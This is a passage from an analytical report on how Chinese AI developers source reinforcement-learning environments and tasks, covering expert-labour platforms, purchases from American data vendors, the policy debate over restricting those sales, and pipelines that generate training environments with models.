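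V4 came between those two models. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each in a field such as math or coding, and then trained a single model, on that model's own rollouts, to match the specialists' outputs, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Separate teams can therefore build environments for separate fields and combine the results later. For tasks that need a rubric, the model being trained also acted as the judge, and RL improved its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this required only a small, varied set of human annotations. The method is attractive for a developer with few experts, but a model that grades itself may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

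Followers also need somewhere to run these tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 environments at once. At 64 rollouts per task, that is enough for about 156 tasks. A single cluster of DeepSeek's sandbox system runs hundreds of thousands of environments, and 200,000 would be enough for about 3,100 tasks. The sandboxes mainly need ordinary processors and memory, which Lambert's hosts were not short of. DeepSeek's system also logs every command and its result, so an interrupted rollout can resume without repeating earlier steps.

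Alibaba has gone furthest in doing without human labour, at least for online research. Its *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully automatic process for making training data and a custom environment for each stage of training. Alibaba released the model and the training framework, so other followers can start from them. Online research suits this approach because a model can build a question around a fact it has already found, whereas it is harder to know in advance what a good legal memo should contain.

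Followers differ in how much compute they put into post-training. For V3.2, DeepSeek's post-training compute was more than 10% of its pretraining compute, about twice the share that Kourabi and Patel estimated for Alibaba's Qwen team. Some leaders had low shares too. Kourabi and Patel estimated that Google's was probably under 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, though Google has since raised it.

Developers that devote similar shares of compute to RL can still use very different amounts. If a leader uses ten times as much pretraining compute as a follower, and each uses 10% of its pretraining amount for RL, the leader also uses ten times as much RL compute. DeepSeek listed too little post-training compute among the main weaknesses of open models, and found that V3.2 kept improving as its RL budget grew. It increased tasks and compute together, so the improvement does not show which had limited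 the model.

### Experts, platforms and new vendors

Chinese developers can hire professionals cheaply. ByteDance launched an expert platform called Xpert in 2025, and Alibaba launched Siriser in January 2026. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site Rest of World, describes teachers, engineers, architects and writers who show a model how they do their jobs. A task can take several hours and generally pays 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75). An earlier report gave a range of 300 to 1,000 yuan for specialist work in finance, law and medicine.

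American vendors pay far more. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so they would receive roughly $670 for a task that sells for $1,000, around nine times the top of the usual Chinese range. But the two payments may not be for the same work. An architect who explains how to structure a building proposal has supplied a useful example, but someone still has to turn it into a task with an environment and a verifier.

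Xpert says it has recruited more than 50,000 experts, a figure nobody has audited. Some struggle to get work, and contributors have opened listed tasks only to find that others had already taken them. If that is common, Xpert has more willing workers than tasks, and money, task design or review limits its output.

The platforms put much of the risk of bad work on contributors. Under both companies' terms, the platform decides whether a submission is acceptable and can refuse to pay for one it rejects. This protects the developer's budget, but gives contributors a reason to work quickly and to avoid difficult tasks that might fail review. Siriser's terms also let Alibaba sell what contributors submit, so Alibaba could supply other followers as well as use the work for its own models.

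The Chinese government wants more people to do this work. In June 2026 the National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in annotation, including for RL. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has promoted data labelling as a new job opportunity (Farquharson, 2026, *China's AI Jobs Problem*). China also has a new national certification for AI training specialists, which *Inside China's newest career* (2026), a video on the city of Hangzhou's official website, presents as a sign of the job's growing importance. These measures may bring in more workers, but certification in AI training does not give them the expertise to judge a contract or a diagnosis.

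New vendors are trying to fill the gap that Lambert heard about. The best known is UniPat, which was less than a year old in September 2026, when it was reportedly raising about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba rumoured to be the lead investor. Its founder, Li Kuan, had worked on training and training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. UniPat has published a test with 106 tasks in 23 business programs, and another with 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law that average about 22 rubric criteria each. Copula Lab, whose founder came from MiniMax, is developing long financial tasks in Chinese. Both founders learned what model developers need by working for one, experience that many older labelling firms lack.

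Huxiu found that demand was growing but uneven. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their outside purchases in 2026, and DeepSeek had created jobs for data buyers. MiniMax had only recently begun setting up a purchasing process, and Moonshot seldom bought anything. Quality was still a problem, as many vendors sold fixed recordings of someone completing a task, which cannot respond when a model tries a different route. Some customers had blacklisted suppliers whose data was disorganized. Lambert's hosts may therefore have been right about the market in May, even if it has improved since.

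### Does a large skilled workforce level the field?

Cheap expertise could help a follower cover many kinds of work. One Chinese team told Huxiu that it divides a model's abilities into 80 or 90 professional settings. Another said that 10,000 to 100,000 good items of training data are enough to make a model fairly strong in one field. Together these figures imply a total of 800,000 to 9 million items. At 500 yuan each, the experts' pay would be $60 million to $660 million. At $1,000 each, a typical American price for a task, the total would be $800 million to $9 billion.

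A large Chinese company could afford the lower range. Its upper end is not far above the $500 million a year that, according to EconoTimes, the six largest Chinese developers spend with American data vendors. The calculation treats each item of data as a task, so covering all these fields with environments and verifiers would cost more. It also leaves out checking, which at two hours an item would take 800 to 9,000 people working full-time for a year.

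Young researchers supply some of this labour inside the companies. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter whose author travelled with Lambert, describes student interns as the workhorses of China's leading developers. They stay for one or two years and have full access to data and compute. Lambert also thought Chinese researchers more willing than American ones to do unglamorous work that improves the final model. Building containers and tracking down broken tests are work of that kind, but a student who does them well may still know little about a professional field such as accounting.

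The case against relying on labour is that tasks get longer as models improve. At the doubling time METR reports, they grow roughly tenfold in length each year. If the time an expert needs to write and check a task grew in proportion, the same workforce would produce a tenth as many suitable tasks a year later. A developer could hire more people for a while, but it could not expand its workforce tenfold every year.

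Followers' methods suggest that they see this problem. DeepSeek got most of its 85,000 tasks by automatically processing public code or having a model write questions, and Alibaba advertises that it avoids costly human annotation. People still have to design those processes and decide what counts as good work, so a large workforce remains useful. But an engineer who improves a process that makes 20,000 tasks contributes more than one who builds 20 by hand, and for that work skill matters more than headcount.

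Cheap labour is available to leaders as well as followers. Kourabi and Patel note that the firms selling website copies to American developers hire overseas programmers to build them. Labour in China probably still lowers followers' costs more than leaders', especially for work in Chinese.

### What leaders build with

Some leaders already own the software that others have to imitate. Google's product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs, Sheets, Drive and Maps, while an outside builder has to guess which spreadsheet tasks people do most often and where they get stuck. As of January 2026, Google had not yet trained Gemini on this behaviour, and Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics was a bigger obstacle than the technology.

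A company that owns the software can also hinder competitors by restricting access to it. Google has tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. Kourabi and Patel expect Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict access to their products too. Such restrictions affect other leaders as well as followers. Amazon, for example, blocked OpenAI's shopping agent, and OpenAI then had to negotiate for access.

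Other leaders study the work on site. Anthropic, for example, places engineers inside client companies to map out how the work is done and install its systems. Banks are reluctant to allow this access, but according to Huxiu some agree because they fear a competitor will do so first. The engineers can then see what happens after the model finishes its task, such as whether a budget was better spent. A copied environment cannot show this, because it contains only the consequences its builders thought to include.

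Some followers have detailed user records from their own businesses. Alibaba has records of how people shop on its sites Taobao and Tmall, and Meituan, a delivery company that trains its own models, has records of how people order food. DeepSeek has no comparable business, but it can buy records. The founder of one AI application company told Huxiu that a friend at DeepSeek had advised him to give up his product and sell his data instead. Records of what users did can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, and complete records of a work process for about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500. At those prices, 10,000 user records would cost at most about $4.4 million.

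The vendor Humanlaya looks for bankrupt companies that once had about 100 employees, because their emails, chats and business files show how a whole organisation worked. These records help developers build realistic environments, but they rarely explain why an employee chose one option over another, so an expert has to fill in the reasons. Developers also cannot find out from a bankrupt company whether their model would have done better.

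Leaders have a further advantage because a stronger model helps them tell a hard task from a broken one. DeepSeek kept its general tasks only if its model solved them at least once in 100 attempts, so it probably discarded some sound tasks that were too hard for that model. On a sample of 50 of DeepSeek's artificial tasks, an earlier version of V3.2 succeeded 12% of the time, while the best closed model reached 62%. A leader using the better model could keep more of the hard but solvable tasks for training.

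Followers can get part of this advantage by using the leaders' public models. Lambert found that most of the Chinese AI developers he met were building software with Claude, despite a nominal ban on its use in China. If they also use it to build and test environments, they have much the same help as an engineer in San Francisco, except that they lack access to models the leaders have not yet released.

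Kourabi and Patel write that carefully selected user data allowed Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and its rival Windsurf to post-train competitive models without the resources of a large AI developer. Programmers supply new tasks whenever they ask for help, and whether they keep or delete the code gives some indication of the answer's quality. But post-training starts from a model that someone has already paid to pretrain. Cursor also needed a product that programmers wanted to use before it had any of this data, and a follower cannot get such a product just by assigning more engineers to build environments.

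## Can followers buy environments from the leaders' suppliers?

Chinese developers already buy training data from American vendors, and at least some of it appears to be RL environments. Most of what is publicly known about this trade comes from a Forbes report of August 2026 and an investigation published on 11 November by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

### What the reporting shows

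Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. The figure came from two entrepreneurs who sell data. They based it on estimates of the market's size by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to *The $500M Side Door* in the technology newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Nobody has checked the figure against invoices. It covers all data services, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

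The amounts reported for individual vendors add up to much less. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year and got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, which comes to roughly $30 million a year. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Surge, Turing and others would have to account for the remaining $400 million or so. Even if Surge made a fifth of its roughly $1 billion in revenue in China, about half of the remainder would still be unexplained.

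Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) also gives a lower estimate, putting China's core budget for high-end data at one to two billion yuan, or about $150 million to $300 million. This figure and the $500 million one could both be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling, but then Chinese developers spend far less than $500 million on American environments.

ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied, so the list doesn't show that all nine sold environments. In the most specific case, data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but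 didn't identify what Alibaba bought.

The evidence of demand is better. When American vendors' sales teams went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, they met Chinese developers who had brought lists of what they wanted to buy. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. According to Roko's Basilisk, AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose their customers, Mercor declined to comment, and none of the three denied selling to Chinese developers.

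### How much bought environments help

SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites this belief to support restricting such sales. But SemiAnalysis published no contract and no comparison with the same models trained without the purchases. Its claim also fits poorly with Huxiu's report that Moonshot seldom buys data, although Moonshot's habits may have changed between the two accounts.

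Mercor has published a direct test, which EconoTimes describes. Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B model. On a separate set of 480 problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% (about 77 problems) to 27.29% (about 131).

At the usual $200 to $2,000 a task, 1,928 tasks would cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. The compute might cost about as much. At the earlier estimates of $32 to $2,400 for 320 rollouts per task, it would cost $60,000 to $4.6 million. Any large Chinese developer could afford both the tasks and the compute.

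Mercor sells tasks like these, so it benefits from reporting a large gain. The test compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much Alibaba could have gained from tasks it made itself. If the 480 problems closely resemble the training tasks, the model may have improved less on other work. Still, the result makes it plausible that a follower can buy a substantial improvement in one kind of work for a few million dollars. It doesn't show that Alibaba bought these tasks, and Mercor's guide mentions no such purchase.

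### What limits buying

A leader can buy exclusive rights to an environment for four to five times the usual price. If the same premium applies to tasks, $100 million buys 100,000 non-exclusive tasks at $1,000 each, or 20,000 to 25,000 exclusive ones. Splitting the money evenly buys 60,000 to 62,500 tasks in total. A leader that keeps tasks from followers therefore gets far fewer tasks itself, unless it has money to spare and is limited by the supply of good tasks.

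The premium may also indicate how many buyers vendors expect for an ordinary environment. A vendor that gives up all other sales for four to five times the price presumably expects that it would otherwise find about four or five buyers, some of whom may be Chinese.

Exclusive contracts also leave vendors free to reuse their know-how. Roko's Basilisk explains that vendors develop their methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use those methods to make a standard package for several buyers. The package includes grading rules and a choice of problems that American companies settled on only after long internal arguments. Forbes reported that ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese developers spend testing training methods. The leader has in effect paid for part of the follower's research, even if the follower never gets the leader's own tasks.

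Ready-made packages arrive later than custom ones. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a package designed six months ago contains tasks about a third as long as those suited to the best current models. Those tasks would be about right for a follower six months behind. The delay therefore hurts a follower less than it would hurt a leader, though a developer that trains only on such packages will tend to stay behind.

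A standard package also cannot target the weaknesses of a particular model. Dagher describes how leading developers run experiments, find what a model still cannot do, and return to the vendor for new simulated workplaces, better grading or different experts. A follower that buys the finished package may find that its model has already mastered a third of the tasks and never solves another third. To get the same fit, the follower would need custom work, which takes time and close contact with the vendor. Mercor has hired a manager to handle customers in the region, so it may be preparing to offer custom work there.

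Vendors depend heavily on American customers, which gives those customers some power over whom else a vendor serves. 茄子 reports that Mercor's main customers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of them objected, Mercor would probably give up $30 million a year in Chinese business to keep the contract. Large customers can leave quickly, as Meta did when it suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

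The vendors also have a reason to keep selling, since reselling a finished package costs them almost nothing. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as paying contractors, was 33% in the second quarter. If resales had no direct costs, $30 million of them would earn Mercor about as much gross profit as $90 million of custom work at that margin.

Roko's Basilisk concludes that sales to China sustain part of the vendors' business and that only a law will end them. This dependence seems exaggerated for Mercor. Even $30 million of pure profit from China would be less than 5% of its annual gross profit at the rate it was earning in June. AfterQuery may be more dependent. Scale AI walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds without a law requiring it to, though its rivals kept selling to Chinese companies.

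### Is the lead in task spending larger than the lead in compute?

Whether scarce tasks help followers depends on how the leaders' advantage in tasks compares with their advantage in compute. Nobody has published the size of any developer's task stock, but spending allows a rough comparison.

| Leaders' side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion: leading developers' combined data budgets, 2026 forecast | $500 million: six developers' spending with American vendors | over 20 |
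| Over $10 billion: the same | $150–300 million: China's core budget for high-end data | over 33 to over 67 |
| About $4 billion: annual revenue of Mercor, Surge and Handshake | $500 million | 8 |
| $1 billion: the sum Anthropic discussed spending on environments in a year | $83 million: the average for each of the six developers | 12 |
| About $800 billion: American data-centre investment, 2026 | $139 billion: Chinese investment in AI infrastructure, 2026 | 6 |

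The last row compares spending on compute, using estimates by the research firm Rhodium as reported in ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026). *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that Rhodium itself puts China's build-out at 15–20% of the American level, which makes the American build-out five to seven times as large. Every row on task spending shows a higher ratio. Taken at face value, these ratios mean the leaders have a larger advantage in tasks than in compute, so a shortage of tasks would help them keep their lead.

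The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. The $10 billion and the $4 billion cover more than RL tasks, and the $4 billion includes sales to smaller developers and some to China. The $500 million excludes what Chinese developers spend on their own staff and on Chinese vendors, where the same money buys more expert time. Suppose they spend another $500 million on these, and each dollar buys three times as much as it does from an American vendor. Their total spending would then be worth $2 billion at American prices, and the ratio of the leaders' $10 billion to it would be 5 instead of 20. Including the leaders' spending on their own staff would raise the ratio again.

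Spending also overstates the leaders' advantage if total cost rises with the square of the number of tasks, as in the earlier example. Twenty times the money then buys only about 4.5 times as many tasks. That is slightly less than the compute ratio, so the shortage would help followers a little.

The compute figures have similar problems. Companies use data centres to serve customers as well as to train models, and one year's investment does not measure the computing power a developer has available. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, so a dollar probably buys them less computing power, and the true compute ratio may be well above six. All but one of the comparisons are between groups of companies, not individual developers. The task ratios range from about 5 to over 60, and the compute ratio may be 6, or 10 or more, so the figures do not establish which advantage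 is larger.

### The dispute over restricting sales

In August 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that data vendors must stop working for Chinese developers if they want US government contracts. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes him objecting to American companies that "package up our best human expertise and sell it" to firms tied to China's military. The threat could work on some vendors, since Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. But a vendor with no government business would have no such contracts to lose.

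Chinese state media replied within days. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a Global Times article republished by People's Daily Online, portrayed the demand as a sign of American anxiety and pointed out that one of the vendors got only about 2% of its quarterly revenue from China. That small share also supports McCaul's side, because this vendor could stop selling to China and lose little revenue.

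Dagher proposes a broader rule. A February 2024 executive order and the Justice Department regulation that followed already forbid or restrict bulk sales to China of Americans' personal data, such as genomes and location records. The regulation excludes data that does not relate to an individual, so it leaves out most training data. Dagher wants a new executive order to extend it to AI development services, including RL environments and experts' worked reasoning. Under the proposal, vendors could not sell directly to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to establish who owned the customer and what it would train with the data.

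The rule would exempt open-source environments and datasets that anyone can get, so followers could still use everything that American researchers release publicly. Dagher includes that exemption partly because the US Constitution protects speech and the law behind the existing regulation does not let the president directly restrict "informational materials". A service built to a customer's specification is easier to regulate than a published file.

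#### The case for restriction

Supporters argue that American vendors have experience that Chinese firms cannot quickly replace. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75% of the market. Mercor recruited 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, to build one recent set of simulated firms. Each spent five to ten days on it, for a total of 1,280 to 2,560 days of skilled work, not counting the staff who managed it. A co-founder of Z.ai has complained that China's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered".

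Followers also save compute by buying environments. Vendors use frontier models to generate data and judge attempts, and Mercor's chief executive has said that the company spends more on this than on its employees. A Chinese developer that buys the finished environments therefore benefits from computation done on chips it may be unable to buy, and keeps its own scarce chips free for other work.

The more of its tasks a follower gets from these vendors, the more a ban would slow it. In the two-input model, with an elasticity of one, equal weights and four-fold annual growth, losing a fifth of its tasks would put a follower about one month further behind, and losing half would put it three months further behind. With a weight of 5% on tasks instead of 50%, losing half would set it back about nine days. These numbers are illustrative, and a ban would do more damage if the lost tasks were the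 best ones and the follower could not replace them.

#### The case against

A ban would give Chinese vendors the customers their American competitors had to give up. Investors already expect these vendors to grow. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes one that was valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders. If $500 million a year moved to such firms, they could hire more experts and learn from more demanding customers. Over several years, a ban might therefore leave China with a stronger data industry than it would otherwise have had.

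For now, though, many of them are poor substitutes. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the people doing the work got only 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The first 5% of the data was carefully made and the other 95% was padding. Large Chinese developers now test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help. This testing will gradually push out bad vendors, but it uses compute and researchers' time. A ban would probably hurt most in its first year or two, while developers are still identifying the bad vendors.

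Another objection is that enforcement would be difficult, because a dataset is a file, which a company can copy and pass on through a third country far more easily than a shipment of chips. Dagher replies that vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, so checking who they are is practical. Existing law also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of penalties from a $300 million pool, and each large vendor has tens of thousands of contractors who might report a violation. This reply is fairly convincing for a custom project, where the vendor and the developer work together for months, but less so for a ready-made package that a small company buys and resells.

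A ban on sales would not stop theft or leaks either. Huxiu's earlier report says Mercor lost 4 terabytes of data in its breach. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the breach may shape competition between the two countries, and says that America's advantage in specialised data is rapidly vanishing. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models. Dagher, citing the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes this practice to China's weak data industry. If so, a ban could make it more common.

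Roko's Basilisk also raises a problem of principle. Contractors in dozens of countries make this data, and a government that wanted to control all of it would have to decide which kinds of professional knowledge its citizens may sell abroad. Dagher's rule avoids part of this problem by regulating companies instead of individual experts, but it leaves Chinese developers free to hire the same experts directly.

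The lost revenue would be about 5% of the leading developers' data budgets if both the $500 million and the $10 billion are right. The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that restrictions would still damage American open-source work, because only the two or three richest developers could build their own networks of experts. His argument holds only if vendors would shrink or raise their prices a great deal after losing Chinese customers. That seems unlikely for Mercor but is more plausible for a vendor that makes much of its profit by reselling packages in China.

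A narrower rule could cover only dangerous subjects. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology might have military or criminal uses, but it did not establish that any reported sale included such environments. It also cautioned that training on ordinary coding does not necessarily make a model good at hacking. Tencent's request in Seoul shows some demand for cybersecurity data. Such a rule would cost vendors less, but it would do little to preserve a general lead in office work or programming.

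#### Where the rules stand

When Dagher wrote in September 2026, almost no American law covered vendors' dealings with Chinese developers, and both his rule and McCaul's condition were only proposals. The US government has continued to focus on compute. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* reports that in November the government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting overseas data centres full of Nvidia chips.

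The Chinese government has considered controls of its own. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting transfers of important training data out of China. Both countries may therefore try to keep data from each other, although American vendors currently have much more that the other side wants to buy.

In early December the founders of the data companies Scale AI and Micro1 publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Their companies are in the same business as Mercor, so their motives may be commercial as well as patriotic. Mercor's chief executive denied that it was helping China copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He confirmed that Mercor had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue.

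Forbes had put the share at about 2% for the second quarter, but the two figures are close. If Chinese sales stayed near $30 million a year while Mercor's total revenue grew to the $2.8 billion annual rate it forecast for the end of 2026, China's share would fall to about 1%. His open confirmation also suggests that no ban had taken effect by then.

Mercor seems to expect the trade to continue. Two people told The Information that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

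## Can AI models write the environments and verifiers?

AI models already write many of the tasks that developers train on. For example, a model wrote almost two-thirds of the 85,000 agent tasks described in DeepSeek's V3.2 report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published comparable figures. Researchers have published the full procedure for several pipelines that generate tasks with models. Some turn the history of real code into tasks, while others have a model invent a program and the tasks for it.

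### Tasks from real code

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collected about 450,000 proposed code changes from more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories on GitHub. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a single reported issue, and it added or altered tests, which left about 153,400 candidates. They split each into the fix, which became the reference solution, and the tests, which became the verifier.

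The hard part is installing each program with the right version of everything it depends on. Badertdinov and colleagues had an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, read files such as the installation guide and write as many as three installation recipes. If a recipe failed, the model read the error log and corrected the recipe. This process produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

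A program then checked that the human's repair fixed the failing tests without breaking others. Only 21,336 tasks remained, or 14% of the candidates. DeepSeek later ran the same check on its own coding tasks.

These checks cannot show whether the issue report is clear or whether the tests would accept a different correct repair. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore used the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified to train a model to predict such faults. Its labels are a weak substitute for human review. It judged the soundness of the tests correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. It judged the clarity of the report correctly 79% of the time, no better than always choosing the more common label.

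*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the method to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, still without manual checking. But every such task needs a problem that someone has already reported, fixed and tested.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit by breaking working programs. An AI agent installed 128 repositories, a human checked each installation, and models or simple programs then added bugs. Yang and colleagues kept a bug if it made at least one passing test fail. The original code contained the solution, and a model could write the issue report from the bug and a failing test.

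They compared four ways of planting bugs by training a model with 7 billion weights on the same number of successful rollouts from each. The last column shows the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

| How the bug was made | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per attempt | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds an error to a function | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 8.8% |
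| A program alters the code at random | 40.2% | Almost nothing | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past change | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 9.2% |

Asking a model directly for a bug most often produced one that broke a test, but those bugs were the least useful for training. The scores for the other three methods are too close to rank. Yang and colleagues made 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work. The $1,360 comes to less than three cents a task, but it covered issue reports for only about 10,000 of them.

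*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real repairs in reverse to make planted bugs more realistic. Its bugs ranked as more likely to occur in real development in 56% or 61% of comparisons, depending on the version. This is a modest improvement, since 50% would mean no difference.

### Software invented from scratch

Most office work has no public history like GitHub's. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that instead used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate 1,000 applications, starting from 100 website names.

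For an online shop, for example, GPT-5 first writes ten tasks that a customer or employee might want done. It then designs a database with the tables those tasks need and fills it with sample customers and orders. Next it plans an interface, a set of tools such as one for cancelling an order, and writes the code for those tools, which averages about 2,000 lines per application. Finally, it writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after a rollout. If the generated code or data causes an error, GPT-5 receives the error message and can try again up to five times.

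| Stage | Success rate | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the application | Not reported | $0.43 |
| Write tasks | Not reported | $0.56 |
| Design the database | 88.3% | $3.59 |
| Create sample records | 88.2% | $13.75 |
| Plan the tools | Not reported | $23.74 |
| Write the code | 86.8% | $12.81 |
| Write the checks | Not reported | $2.21 |
| Total | | $57.09 |

An environment with ten tasks therefore costs roughly 57 cents. Most errors were fixed with one retry, but code that runs without errors can still be wrong. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 finished environments, it found at least one bug in 74% of them and classified 14% of the tasks as blocked by bugs.

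Partly because of such faults, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 read each rollout along with the results of the code checks and make the final decision on the reward. RL with code checks alone raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on BFCLv3, a test of tool use, from 54.9% to 55.7%, while RL with GPT-5 as the judge raised it to 64.5%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using a leading developer's model as a verifier.

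That judge cost about $1.80 per training step, or $173 for the longest runs, so a follower with access to GPT-5 could easily afford it. An open-weight substitute was less reliable. When Wang and colleagues had models judge the same rollouts five times, Qwen3.5-122B gave inconsistent verdicts on 24% of them and GPT-5.1 on 9%.

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, put more effort into testing the software. One model called an environment's tools 100 times, sometimes with deliberately invalid requests, while another checked whether the tools responded correctly. The researchers discarded environments that scored below 85%. Each environment cost roughly $1, three-quarters of it for this testing. Each scenario, made up of starting data, a task and its checks, cost another 6 cents.

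In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) focused on difficulty, first measuring how often the model they wanted to train solved an existing command-line task. A second model then rewrote the task's instructions, files, solution, tests and container together, making the task harder, easier or simply different. The target was a pass rate of 50%, where GRPO's updates are largest. The researchers kept the new task only if its solution passed its tests, which took about three attempts per accepted task.

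### What models learned

All three projects tested their models on benchmarks outside the training set. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight models in the first two projects and the 35-billion-weight model in the third.

| Source | Environments | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 526 | BFCLv3 | 53.8% | 65.9% |
| | | τ²-bench | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| | | MCP-Universe | 6.7% | 11.2% |
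| Song, Chang and colleagues | 191 | BFCLv3, multi-turn part | 28.9% | 41.9% |
| | | Tau-Bench | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| | | ACEBench-Agent | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues | 100 | Terminal-Bench core | 40.0% | 49.2% |
| | | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 23.0% | 29.4% |
| | | SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 77.1% |

The gains are substantial for such cheap environments, but smaller on difficult work. On BFCLv3, Wang and colleagues' model improved by 27 points on tasks that needed few tool calls and by only 1 point on those that needed the most. Simpler ways of generating tasks achieved much of what Wu, Yang and colleagues' method did, and their method beat the best of these by 1.3 to 2.4 points on each test.

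The second project also used imitation. Song, Chang and colleagues first trained their model on a larger model's successful rollouts, and this step provided 8 of the 13 points it gained on the multi-turn test. RL without imitation raised the 8-billion-weight model's score by almost 9 points, but raised a 1.7-billion-weight model's score by only about 2.

Results from autumn 2026 are larger. *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built 448 services, such as email and calendars, and combined several in each task so that the model had to carry information between them. After training, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 10.3% to 32.3% on AutomationBench, a set of 600 simulated office workflows, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 25.5%.

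Most of that improvement came from imitating successful rollouts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 36.3%. RL contributed only 1.2 points of the 9.2-point average gain across eight tests. The environments were mainly useful for producing and selecting good examples to imitate. The model scored 33.3% on AutomationBench after imitating 1,000 rollouts in environments that combined services, but only 12.8% after imitating 1,000 in single-service environments.

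A harder test for a model is to write verifiers good enough to improve a stronger model. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to build 5,465 environments from real open-source applications, public datasets and business procedures. In the paper's setup, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 32.3% on AutomationBench and Qwen3.8-27B scored 37.6%. RL with DeepSeek's verifiers raised Qwen's score to 40.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Qwen's training reward kept rising after its test score had levelled off, so much of the later training did not carry over to new tasks.

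Jiang and colleagues also compared their environments with those from earlier pipelines. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to imitate 2,229 successful rollouts from each set of environments, all produced by the same model. Qwen's AutomationBench score rose from 16.0% to 29.5% with their environments, 21.5% with Agent World Model's and 16.8% with EnvScaler's. Cheap environments that help a small model may therefore do little for a larger one.

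But the comparison somewhat favours Jiang and colleagues, because they designed their environments for business workflows like those in the test and used Agent World Model's code checks without its GPT-5 judge. On MCP-Mark, another test of tool use, all the earlier pipelines they tried raised the score from 42.5% to between 59% and 64%, while their own environments raised it to 72.4%.

### Why a model can write tasks it mostly fails

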